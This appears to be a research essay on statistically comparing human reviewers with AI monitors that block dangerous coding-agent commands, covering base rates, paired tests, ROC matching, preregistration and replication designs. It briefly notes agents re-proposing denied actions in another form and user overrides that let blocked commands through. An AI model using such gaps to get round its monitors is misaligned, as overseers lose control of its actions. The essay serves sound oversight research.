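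A study needs many harmless cases to show that false alarms are rare enough. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small language models rate 50 agent sessions, half of them malicious, and no harmless session's average rating came close to suspicious. But zero false alarms in 25 harmless sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 11%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

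Rarity also changes how to read reports from customers. Anthropic writes that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block by auto mode, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions averaging about 26 reviewed actions would produce that figure even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous. Some of the blocks may well have prevented damage, but we can't tell from the percentage.

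Low precision is tolerable when a false alarm only leads to a retry, as it usually does with auto mode. It is a bigger problem if a person has to review every block, because they would read 45 harmless cases for each dangerous one and might stop taking the alarms seriously. Still, 2% of the actions they reviewed would be dangerous, compared with 0.01% without the monitor's filtering. If they instead reviewed only the actions the monitor had allowed, about one in 90,000 would be dangerous. People become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them, which Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox.

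### Measuring and countering the effect

The most direct way to measure the effect is to assign participants at random to different base rates, as Sawyer and Hancock did. To keep the items equal, researchers could show everyone the same dangerous command at the same point in the session and vary only how many other dangerous commands came before it. Any difference in the catch rate for that command would come from the earlier prompts. The monitor could judge the command once without the earlier prompts and once with each version of them, which would show whether the base rate affects it as little as its makers assume.

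Low base rates are expensive to study because few of the decisions involve dangerous actions. If 300 participants each judge 100 actions, a base rate of 20% yields 6,000 decisions about dangerous actions, but a base rate of 1% yields only 300. Researchers probably can't afford to test at 1 in 10,000, but they can measure the trend across the rates they can afford and calculate precision for the rest. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, since the true one is rarely known. For people, each calculation should use the catch and false-alarm rates measured nearest to that base rate, because both can change with it.

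Long sessions with few targets are closer to real supervision. In simulated video surveillance, people shown two threats in two hours missed about 45% of them, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Such a session combines rarity with the vigilance decrement (the decline in detection over time), so researchers who want to separate the two effects also need a group that watches for just as long but is shown many threats.

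Routine test items can counter the prevalence effect as well as measure it. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested such items with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real images contained a T, and the students got no feedback on these images. The researchers then added 50 test images with feedback. Some students saw a T in all 50, scattered among the real images, while others saw a T in only half, with all the test images in one block. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets without a measurable rise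 in false alarms.

The scattered test images seem to help by making targets feel common. They raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%, and a further experiment suggested that feedback wasn't what made them work. They helped only with similar targets, though. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test images. Testing programmers with fake deletions might therefore do little to help them spot a data leak.

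Epping and colleagues tried a related remedy on a medical labelling platform, where people labelled a mix of real images and test images and received feedback on the test images. Throughout, 20% of the real images showed cancer cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the test images showed cancer cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

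Adding reviewers is less dependable. In the blood-cell experiments with 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancer cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed slightly more because most people made the same mistake. If three of Anthropic's testers had voted independently on each command, a majority would have blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands. Letting any one of the three block a command would have raised that to about 35%, with more false alarms.

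A coding agent could routinely test its users with the method from Anthropic's trial, occasionally replacing the text of a harmless prompt with a dangerous command and telling the user afterwards. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is really dangerous, testing 1 in 100 would make danger appear about a hundred times as common. The tests would also interrupt people's work and could teach them to recognize tests rather than threats. They may not work better than a simpler arrangement. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

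## Scoring people and monitors on equal terms

The counts that Anthropic published from its trial are enough to fill in a complete table of verdicts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### What the 806 disagreements prove

Only the 806 commands on which the two sides disagreed can show which caught more, because the other 247 count equally for both. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two kinds of disagreement. If testers and auto mode had the same underlying catch rate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and each side would win about 403. The test statistic is

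(800 − 6)² / (800 + 6) = 782

If the true catch rates were equal, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 782 is far too large to be due to chance. The catch rates differ by 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 78.

Sampling error among the testers is therefore a minor worry. With a tenth as many testers and a split of 80 to 1, the statistic would still be 77. But the test can't detect bias. If low pay, vague instructions or an unrealistic task made every tester less careful, the counts would be just as lopsided and the statistic just as large. The test also assumes that each pair of verdicts is independent of the others, which is doubtful if many testers saw the same command.

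Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation from the difference between them. In Anthropic's trial, pairing removes very little because the testers' verdicts correlated only weakly with auto mode's (about 0.09). The interval is ±2.7 points with pairing and ±2.8 without.

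### Shared misses

The correlation between testers' misses and auto mode's misses is weak but probably real. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught and 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). Both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their misses were unrelated. Most of the shared misses occurred because testers missed nearly everything.

Inattention may hide a stronger link between what testers catch and what auto mode catches. If only 23% of testers read the command and the rest approved whatever appeared, those who read it would have caught about 64% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 22% of those it missed.

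Some commands may have been hard for any reviewer to recognise as dangerous. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, lets researchers who are planning a test specify the share of items whose difficulty affects both models. Doubtful labels would also produce shared misses, since neither side has a reason to block a harmless command. In the extreme case where all 110 commands missed by both sides were harmless, auto mode's catch rate would rise to 99.4% and the testers' only to 15.2%. Bad labels could therefore explain nearly all of auto mode's misses but hardly any of the testers'.

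Independent experts could settle this by judging the commands without seeing either verdict. They would need to check a sample of the commands that auto mode blocked as well as the ones it missed, because if they rechecked only its misses, every correction would raise its score.

Whichever explanation is right, a second reviewer like these testers would add little. If a command had been stopped whenever either the tester or auto mode objected, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. An attentive person who caught 60% of dangerous commands in general, but 22% of those auto mode missed, would bring the combined rate to about 91.5%. Assuming that they also caught 60% of auto mode's misses would give an estimate of almost 96%.

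### How many commands the trial really tested

Anthropic hasn't said how many different commands its 1,053 testers saw, and a monitor usually gives the same verdict on a repeated command. If 100 testers see the same command, the trial provides data on 100 people but only one command.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, applies to repeated measurements:

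design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the average number of decisions per command, and ρ measures how similar the verdicts on the same command are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 1,053 decisions on 50 commands, k would be about 21. If auto mode always gave the same verdict on the same command, the design effect would also be about 21, and the effective sample size would be 50.

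The table shows how uncertain auto mode's 89% would be if its verdicts were perfectly consistent:

| Distinct commands | 95% interval for auto mode's catch rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1,053 | 87% to 91% |
| 100 | 81% to 94% |
| 50 | 77% to 95% |
| 9 | 57% to 98% |

These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The textbook formula would put the upper limit for nine commands at 109%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that formula with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that it also fails when items come in related groups.

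Auto mode's verdicts varied when AmPermBench actions were resubmitted, so it isn't perfectly consistent. If its ρ were 0.5, its decisions on 50 commands would have an effective sample size of about 95. ρ is probably much lower for the testers, because their decisions depend heavily on who is reading. At 0.1, their effective sample size would be about 350. Using few commands therefore makes the monitor's score less certain than the people's, even when both are based on the same number of decisions.

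In the nine-command case, auto mode would have caught eight commands and missed one. A test that counts commands instead of testers would give a p-value of 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than McNemar's test seems to provide. The evidence of shared misses would almost disappear, because the 5.2% would come from testers' responses to a single command. Auto mode would still be well ahead, since the lower end of its interval is 57%. But a 10-point gap in another study could easily come from the choice of commands.

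### Clark's warning about items

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers for testing people on a few words and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that this fallacy can raise the false positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases.

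The fallacy can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed scans of the amygdala, a brain region that responds to emotional images, from 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the difference between the amygdala's responses to faces and shapes was 26 times its margin of uncertainty. When they allowed for differences between individual images, the ratio fell to 2.8. For the smaller difference between angry and fearful faces, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is too low to support any conclusion.

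When each tester sees one command, the uncertainty in the human catch rate has two parts:

variance = (variation within commands / number of testers) + (variation between commands / number of commands)

Suppose a trial uses ten commands, and people's catch rate varies between commands with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 1,053 testers and an average catch rate of 13.6%, the 95% interval would extend about 6.5 points on either side, compared with 2 points if researchers ignored the variation between commands. Hiring ten times as many testers would narrow it only to 6.2 points, because more testers don't reduce the error that comes from using only ten commands. Using 100 commands with the original testers would narrow it to 2.8 points.

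Yan's study shows how much items can differ. Among the people who decided on every action, only 12% blocked the call to the airport, while 79% blocked the public post about travelling. The interval around their 59.6% catch rate is 53% to 66% if we treat their 238 decisions on overreach as independent, but it widens to roughly 40% to 80% if we treat the seven actions as a sample from all the ways an assistant could overstep.

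Yan fitted one statistical model that treats the actions as a sample in this way. The percentage-point differences between the study's arms come from another model, which accounts for repeated decisions by one person but treats the seven actions as the only ones of interest. Those differences are more reliable than the catch rate because every arm used the same seven actions, but they might change with a different set of actions.

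### Catch rates at the same false-alarm rate

More commands would make a catch rate more precise, but a comparison also needs the false alarm rate, because people and a monitor with similar catch rates can differ widely in false alarms. This has happened in breast screening, where researchers have compared people with AI for years. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* found that radiologists caught 69.9% of cancers and an AI system caught 67.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the radiologists raised false alarms on 22.4% of healthy women and the AI on only 7.0%.

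Studies have to measure a person's catch rate and false-alarm rate in the same session, because a person's readiness to block changes with the instructions, the pace of work and the mix of items.

If either the people or the monitor catch more and raise fewer false alarms, they are better no matter how serious each kind of mistake is. Otherwise, researchers can adjust the monitor until its false-alarm rate matches the people's, then compare catch rates. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* did this with an AI that scores each image for suspicion. At the human false-alarm rate of about 21%, the AI caught 92.1% of breasts with cancer and the average reader caught 87.5%, a borderline difference (p = 0.051). When the researchers matched catch rates instead, the AI's false-alarm rate fell to 12%. When they counted individual lesions instead of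 breasts, the AI's lead in catch rate grew from 4.6 points to 7.7 and became statistically significant.

Auto mode gives only a yes or no, but its quick filter and full monitor can serve as two settings, with false-alarm rates of 8.5% and 0.4% in Anthropic's March tests. Using the filter's verdict on a random 32% of actions and the full monitor's on the rest would produce 3% false alarms and a catch rate of about 86%. Researchers can compare that catch rate with the rate for people who also block 3% of harmless actions, provided that the people and the monitor judged the same items. Researchers should choose the mix using separate items, because otherwise they would be tuning the monitor to the test.

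A fuller comparison plots the monitor's catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each person is a single point on the same plot. If that point is below the curve, the monitor could catch more at the same false-alarm rate. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) plotted doctors predicting birth defects and found that their average lay well below the machine's curve.

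Averaging people's results can understate their ability, though. Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of dangerous commands with 2% false alarms, and a more suspicious one catches 95% with 34%. They are equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (both have a d′ of about 2.05). Their average is a catch rate of 72.5% with 18% false alarms, but a single reviewer with the same ability would catch about 87% at that false-alarm rate. A monitor could therefore beat the average by 14 points without being any better than either person. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) provides a method for estimating average human performance in medical studies, and researchers could apply it to people who review agents if each person judged enough items.

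Researchers can't match Anthropic's testers with auto mode until the company publishes the testers' false-alarm rate. Even if the testers never blocked a harmless command, the choice between them and auto mode would depend on how much harm false alarms and misses cause. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would block about 53 more harmless commands than the testers for each additional dangerous one it stopped. That would be worthwhile if a false alarm delayed work by a few seconds and a missed command destroyed a database.

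### When a block is final

In the trial, a tester's click and auto mode's verdict were both final, but in Claude Code a block may not be. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software lists recently blocked actions and lets the user approve one so that the agent can retry it. The user can also clear some blocks by typing a message that gives permission, but the message must name the specific danger. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user must also name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite.

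OpenAI's monitor also sends some decisions back to people. Trębacz and colleagues report that in the snapshot from inside the company, the agent responded to seven rejections by finding a safer route in four cases and stopping to ask the user in three. If the user then approves the original action, it goes ahead even though the monitor caught it.

Yan's study shows how much the endpoint can change a score, because people made the final decision on every action that the model flagged:

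| What counts as a block | Overreach blocked | Required actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model flags the action | 100% | 27% |
| A person denies an action that the model flagged | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| A person denies an action, with no model involved | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The first two rows describe the same system. The model looks excellent at catching overreach if a flag counts as a block, but the system as a whole looks slightly worse than people alone if only the final outcome counts. People also allowed most of the required actions that the model had flagged, which a score based on flags would not reflect.

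User overrides could reduce the share of dangerous commands that auto mode stops from 89% to about 71%. This rough estimate assumes that three in seven blocks reach a user, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and that users approve 46% of those, as in Yan's study. The two rates come from different products and different people, so the estimate is only an illustration. Users may also be more careful when they know that a monitor has blocked the command than when they see an ordinary prompt.

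A person's denial, like a monitor's block, isn't always final, because the agent may propose the same action in another form. Researchers could treat people and monitors equally by letting the agent continue after every denial or block and recording whether the harmful result eventually happens. They could do this safely in a disposable copy of the project.

People and monitors also need comparable information. Before running a command that might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the monitor. A tester who sees only the command has to guess. But the monitor doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read, which a person may be able to look up. Hossain and colleagues found that the amount of context on the screen was associated with a 31-point difference in people's catch rates, so unequal information could account for a large gap. Giving both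 the same information would compare their judgement, whereas a test of the product would give each what it normally provides.

### Choosing the people

A monitor's lead also depends on which people it is compared with. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a Korean study of 200 mammograms that measured how well readers ranked cancers above healthy cases (the area under the ROC curve). The AI scored 0.915, breast specialists 0.813 and general radiologists 0.684. On the same images, the AI's lead over the general radiologists was more than twice its lead over the specialists.

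A monitor should be compared with whatever it would replace. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, auto mode was replacing ordinary users who click through prompts between other tasks, so a hurried reviewer was a reasonable comparison. A hurried reviewer would be the wrong comparison if the monitor were replacing an engineer who is protecting a production database and reads every command.

Nobody has compared auto mode with that engineer on the same items. To match auto mode on the trial's commands, the engineer would have to catch 89% of them. A fair comparison would also include the time that careful review takes. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would need six hours.

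A group of people can catch more harmful commands than one person can, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If any member could block a command and their misses were independent, it would take about 15 of Anthropic's testers to match auto mode's catch rate. If each of them blocked 3% of harmless commands, the group would block about 37%. In practice, matching auto mode would take even more people, because some harmful commands are hard for everyone to catch.

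Breast screening programmes often use two readers and settle disagreements by discussion or arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* therefore compared an AI with the first reader, the second reader and their final joint decision, across 115,973 cases. The AI caught more cancers than any of the three, and its false-alarm rate was no more than 5 percentage points worse. Against the first reader, it found 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 10 more women per 1,000 for further tests. The 5-point margin would be far too wide for an agent monitor, because a monitor that blocked 5% of harmless actions would count as no worse than auto mode, which blocks 0.4%.

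Many organisations will want a person to work with a monitor, and neither one's score alone predicts how well the pair will do. In the Korean study, AI help raised the specialists' catch rate from 74.6% to 88.6% and the generalists' from 52.1% to 79.4%, with almost no change in false alarms. Both groups still had a lower area under the curve than the AI alone. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI help lowered radiologists' catch rate from 81% to 75%, because they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. Their false alarms also fell, from 33% to 14%, so the help may have made them more reluctant to raise an alarm rather than worse at reading images.

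The number of actions a monitor sends to a human reviewer could matter as much as its accuracy. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, criticises evaluations that treat the reviewer as perfect and always available, because each request for approval uses up some of that person's limited attention. A trial of people and monitors working together would therefore need to let the monitor choose what people review, in sessions long enough for them to tire.

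## How to preregister and replicate such a study

Anthropic reported that its testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It could have chosen a cutoff of 30 or 70 prompts instead, and readers can't tell whether it chose 50 before or after seeing the results. Researchers who try several cutoffs and report the most striking one tend to overstate a decline, even unintentionally.

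To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that this plan lets reviewers tell predictions from "postdictions", which are hypotheses formed after seeing the data. Researchers can still explore their data freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before the study begins and agrees to publish the results however they turn out.

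### What a plan can and can't fix

The monitor's side of a comparison needs a preregistered plan at least as much as the human side, because rerunning a monitor with different instructions is quicker and cheaper than rehiring a thousand testers. Suppose a monitor catches 85% of dangerous commands with each of ten sets of instructions, and researchers test each set on 50 commands. If the errors are independent, the best run will score about 92% on average. A paper that reported only that run would overstate the catch rate by about 7 points, and readers would have no way to tell.

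Choices about design and analysis can change a study's conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Vaccaro produced 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules. Some versions showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by reporting only a handful of versions.

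Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents as participants, and the same details matter when an AI monitor is one side of a comparison. Researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and failed responses. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since they could otherwise test many and register only one that works. The plan can include decisions that depend on a pilot study, such as switching to harder items if accuracy is above 90%.

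Preregistration doesn't change what a study measures. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a registered plan. A full plan would have shown how many different commands the trial used and whether the company excluded anyone, but the testers still wouldn't have known that stopping dangerous commands was their job. A plan can also commit researchers to bad labels or an unsuitable sample. Registered reports offer some protection because reviewers can object while researchers can still change the design. They also make it harder for a company to withhold the results of a registered trial because it dislikes them.

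### Yan's plan in practice

Yan's study shows how a registered plan helps readers. Yan predicted that people who wrote rules in advance would spend less time on permissions than people who decided on every action, and that the rules would match people's earlier preferences better than a model's choice of what to ask about. The data supported neither prediction (p = 0.283 and p = 0.805). Without a registered plan, Yan could have dropped both and presented the study as a test of whether written rules weaken protection, the question that produced the standout result.

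The plan also included a correction for multiple tests, because each extra test is another chance for a fluke to fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Under the Holm correction, researchers sort their p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until one fails. Yan registered this correction for the two failed predictions and later applied it to six tests together, as a stricter check. The rule-writers still blocked reliably less overreach than the people who decided on everything (adjusted p = 0.009), but their difference from the people who shared the work with a model did not meet the threshold (adjusted p = 0.068).

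Yan topped up the rule-writing arm because the first 100 submissions had left it with only 16 people after exclusions, compared with 34 and 44 in the other two. Adding participants until a result becomes significant can produce false positives. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the extra recruits weakened the result. In the original sample, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on everything, and after the top-up they blocked 20.1 points less.

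If the software gave each arm an equal chance, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would come up only about once in 600 studies. The exclusions can't explain much of the imbalance, since they removed only six people. The software may have used unequal chances, or people may have given up during the extra step of writing rules. Yan's figures cover only complete submissions, so they leave out anyone who gave up. If impatient people were more likely to leave, the remaining rule-writers would be more careful than average, and the true difference would be larger than the one Yan measured. A count of how many people entered each arm would help show which explanation is right.

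Yan also declined to claim that one arm was no worse than another at allowing the required actions. The three arms allowed similar shares of them, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. To claim that an arm is no worse, researchers must decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and Yan hadn't registered one.

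The margin has to be set before the results are known, because choosing it afterward also decides whether the rule-writers count as no worse. In the original sample, rule-writers allowed 0.7 percentage points more of the required actions than people in the model arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points fewer to 3.4 points more. They would count as no worse with a margin of 5 points, but not with a margin of 1 point.

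### What existing standards ask for

Several reporting standards cover parts of a comparison between people and a monitor. The closest for the monitor's side is STARD-AI, a medical standard for studies of how accurately an AI diagnoses disease. In a monitor trial, danger corresponds to disease, and experts' labels to the confirmed diagnosis. More than 240 people helped develop STARD-AI, which adds or modifies 18 items in an earlier standard (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*).

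Under STARD-AI, researchers report who labelled the cases, whether the labellers could see the AI's results, and how they chose the sample size. They also report how severe the cases were and whether their mix matches the one expected in use. Anthropic's announcement gives hardly any of this information. But STARD-AI has no items on what participants earn or whether researchers warn them, and researchers can leave items blank. One research team entered nothing for sample size, registration, funding or commercial interests in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

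In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed how AI evaluations measure human performance. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), they found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often such details were missing from 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants.

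They then showed how much the missing details can matter by testing 20 models and 100 online participants on the same questions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The results of a permission prompt study could depend just as much on whether participants can scroll up to see what the agent did earlier.

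*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. For human baselines, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with the standard and found that many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all the reports.

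*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines. Two of them are that researchers should disclose support from any company whose product they are testing, and should treat a new causal claim as well supported only if p is below 0.005. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes prompts for explaining what makes a comparison fair and how the choice of model or setup could change the ranking. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that medical standards such as STARD-AI don't directly apply to tests of what general AI models can do, and proposes the VERSIO-AI checklist for such tests.

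### A model protocol

The plan below is one way to combine these standards. It is for a trial that tests whether a commercial monitor does at least as well as programmers who know that reviewing commands is their job. The numbers are examples.

| Part of the plan | What the researchers commit to |
|---|---|
| Population and screening | 750 adults who used a coding agent in the past month. All of them answer questions about programming and shell commands first, and the results for those who pass and fail appear separately. |
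| Pay | $40 for a 45-minute session. Prompts arrive on a fixed schedule, so clicking faster doesn't end the session sooner. |
| Instructions | The exact text, which tells participants to deny anything dangerous or outside the task. |
| Dangerous commands | 750 different commands, one per participant, from writers with no ties to the monitor's maker. Half are blatant and half are subtle. |
| Labels | Three security engineers independently judge all the dangerous commands and a sample of harmless ones, without knowing which is which or seeing any verdicts. The main analysis uses the commands on which they agree. |
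| Base rate and position | One dangerous command among 60 prompts. The software picks its position at random before the session starts. |
| False alarms | The researchers count every denial of a harmless prompt, and the monitor judges the same prompts. |
| Monitor | The product version, settings, instructions and test dates. The first complete run counts, and the researchers report any others separately. |
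| Exclusions | Duplicate accounts, and people who fail an attention check before the session. The results appear with and without these people, along with the number who dropped out. |
| Analysis | Differences in catch rate and false-alarm rate, with 95% intervals that allow for variation between people and between commands. |
| Non-inferiority margin | The monitor counts as no worse if the intervals rule out a catch rate more than 5 points lower and a false-alarm rate more than 1 point higher. |
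| Data release | Anonymous records of every decision, the analysis code, and a random fifth of the commands. |

The plan needs so many commands because of the margin. Suppose the programmers and the monitor both really catch 89% of dangerous commands. To have an 80% chance of showing that the monitor is at most 5 points worse, the researchers need about 615 independent decisions on each side. For the monitor, that means about 615 different commands, because repeating a command adds little information. Starting with 750 allows for losing 135 to dropouts and disputed labels.

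Researchers can't easily guarantee that the monitor stays the same, because a company can update a model it hosts without changing the model's name. Vaccaro recommends recording the dates of access and keeping complete logs. Researchers could also submit the same 50 commands several times on the first day and again on the last. If the verdicts differ more between the two days than within each day, the monitor has probably changed.

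Harmless prompts should be designed as carefully as dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe version that has the same user request and command. For example, a command to clear out old build files and recompile a program is harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the tools it triggers. Automated reviewers that read only the text blocked safe and dangerous versions alike. Adding such pairs to a trial would show whether people's or the monitor's decisions depend on more than a command's wording, if both can inspect the project's files.

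Researchers who don't tell participants about the planted command are deceiving them to some extent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore calls for approval from an ethics board and an explanation to participants afterwards. The explanation makes participants more likely to tell people who haven't taken part yet about the command, so all sessions should take place within a few days.

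### Releasing commands without spoiling them

If researchers put all their commands online, the next version of a monitor may learn them during training, and experienced participants may recognise them. But withholding all the commands prevents others from checking whether they were dangerous.

One compromise is to publish a random sample and leave the rest with an independent organisation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out test sets under controlled access. The organisation could let approved researchers inspect the commands and run new monitors on them itself. Apollo Research did something similar on a small scale when it retested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

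When registering the plan, the researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full file of commands. The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Anyone who later gets access to the file can then confirm that the researchers didn't swap out awkward commands after seeing the results.

Other researchers can do a lot of analysis without reading the commands if the released data include a number and a category for each one. For example, they can work out how much catch rates varied between commands, or whether two commands account for most of the monitor's misses.

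Testing a commercial monitor can expose the commands, because they usually pass through its maker's servers. The researchers need an agreement that the company won't keep the commands or use them for training. They can also check for leaks by comparing later monitors' scores on the published and withheld commands. If a new monitor catches 98% of the published commands and 88% of the withheld ones, it has probably learned the published ones.

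### Replicating Anthropic's trial

An exact replication repeats a study's procedure as closely as possible with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way. If an exact replication produces a different result, the original result may have been a fluke or an error. A different result in a conceptual replication may be due to the change in method.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either kind of replication of Anthropic's trial. The Scale X game from scalex.dev doesn't count as one, because its players knew they were looking for threats and no monitor judged the same commands. Outsiders can't attempt an exact replication without the commands, instructions, pay rate, test environment and version of auto mode that Anthropic used.

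Kang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with tests about images. The published human accuracy on a test called V* was 98.95%, but their participants reached only 60.6% under the most favourable conditions. People looking for small details in a large image may have needed to zoom in, which the new study didn't allow. Without a full account of the original procedure, nobody can be sure that this explains the gap.

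Replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the original, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. That is probably a poor guide to how well Anthropic's 75-point gap between people and a monitor would replicate. Effects tend to shrink because journals favour striking results from small studies, where luck plays a large part. Luck had little to do with Anthropic's gap, which is more likely to change if researchers use different instructions or commands.

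A useful replication would therefore change some of these conditions on purpose. Three obvious ones to vary are the warning, the pay for catches and the base rate. The first two are hard to separate completely, because researchers can't offer a bonus for catching dangerous commands without revealing that there are some. Six arms avoid the impossible combination:

| What participants are told and paid | One dangerous command in 60 prompts | Twelve dangerous commands in 60 prompts |
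|---|---|---|
| No warning, flat fee | Arm closest to Anthropic's trial | Danger is common, but nobody mentions it |
| Warning, flat fee | Participants know their job | Participants know their job and often need to do it |
| Warning, with a bonus for catches and a deduction for false alarms | Money depends on one rare catch | Money depends on frequent catches |

Every participant would see one scored command in the second half of the session, drawn from the same set in every arm. In the arms in the right-hand column, participants would see several other dangerous commands first. The six arms would then differ only in the conditions under study, and differences between commands would largely cancel out.

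If the warning raised the catch rate from 14% to 50% without many more false alarms, much of Anthropic's gap would be due to testers not knowing what they were supposed to do. If only the bonus helped, the problem would be lack of effort. If the catch rate rose only where danger was common, that would suggest that studies with many planted items overstate how well people do. If nothing helped, most participants probably couldn't recognise the commands as dangerous. If catches and false alarms both rose, the change might have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting danger.

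The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that the catch rate is 13.6% without a warning and 25% with one. The number of people needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, 19.3%. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 187 people per arm, or 1,122 for all six, slightly more than Anthropic hired. If 15% of recruits leave before reaching the scored command, the researchers need to start with 220 per arm.

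Other comparisons need different numbers:

| What the researchers want to detect | People per arm |
|---|---:|
| A rise from 13.6% to 25% | 187 |
| The same rise, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% | 318 |
| A rise of the same size from a higher starting point, 25% to 36.4% | 256 |
| A fall from 17% early in a session to 5% late | 106 |

The last row is for a separate trial of the decline that Anthropic reported. Researchers could randomly assign 106 people to see the dangerous command early and 106 to see it late, to find out whether attention falls or whether fast clickers just see more prompts.

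Testing whether a warning helps more when danger is rare takes more people than testing whether it helps overall. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that an interaction like this needs about four times the sample of a main effect. With the two base rates pooled, about 94 people per arm would be enough to detect an 11-point effect of the warning. Detecting an 11-point difference between the warning's effects at the two base rates would take about 374 per arm.

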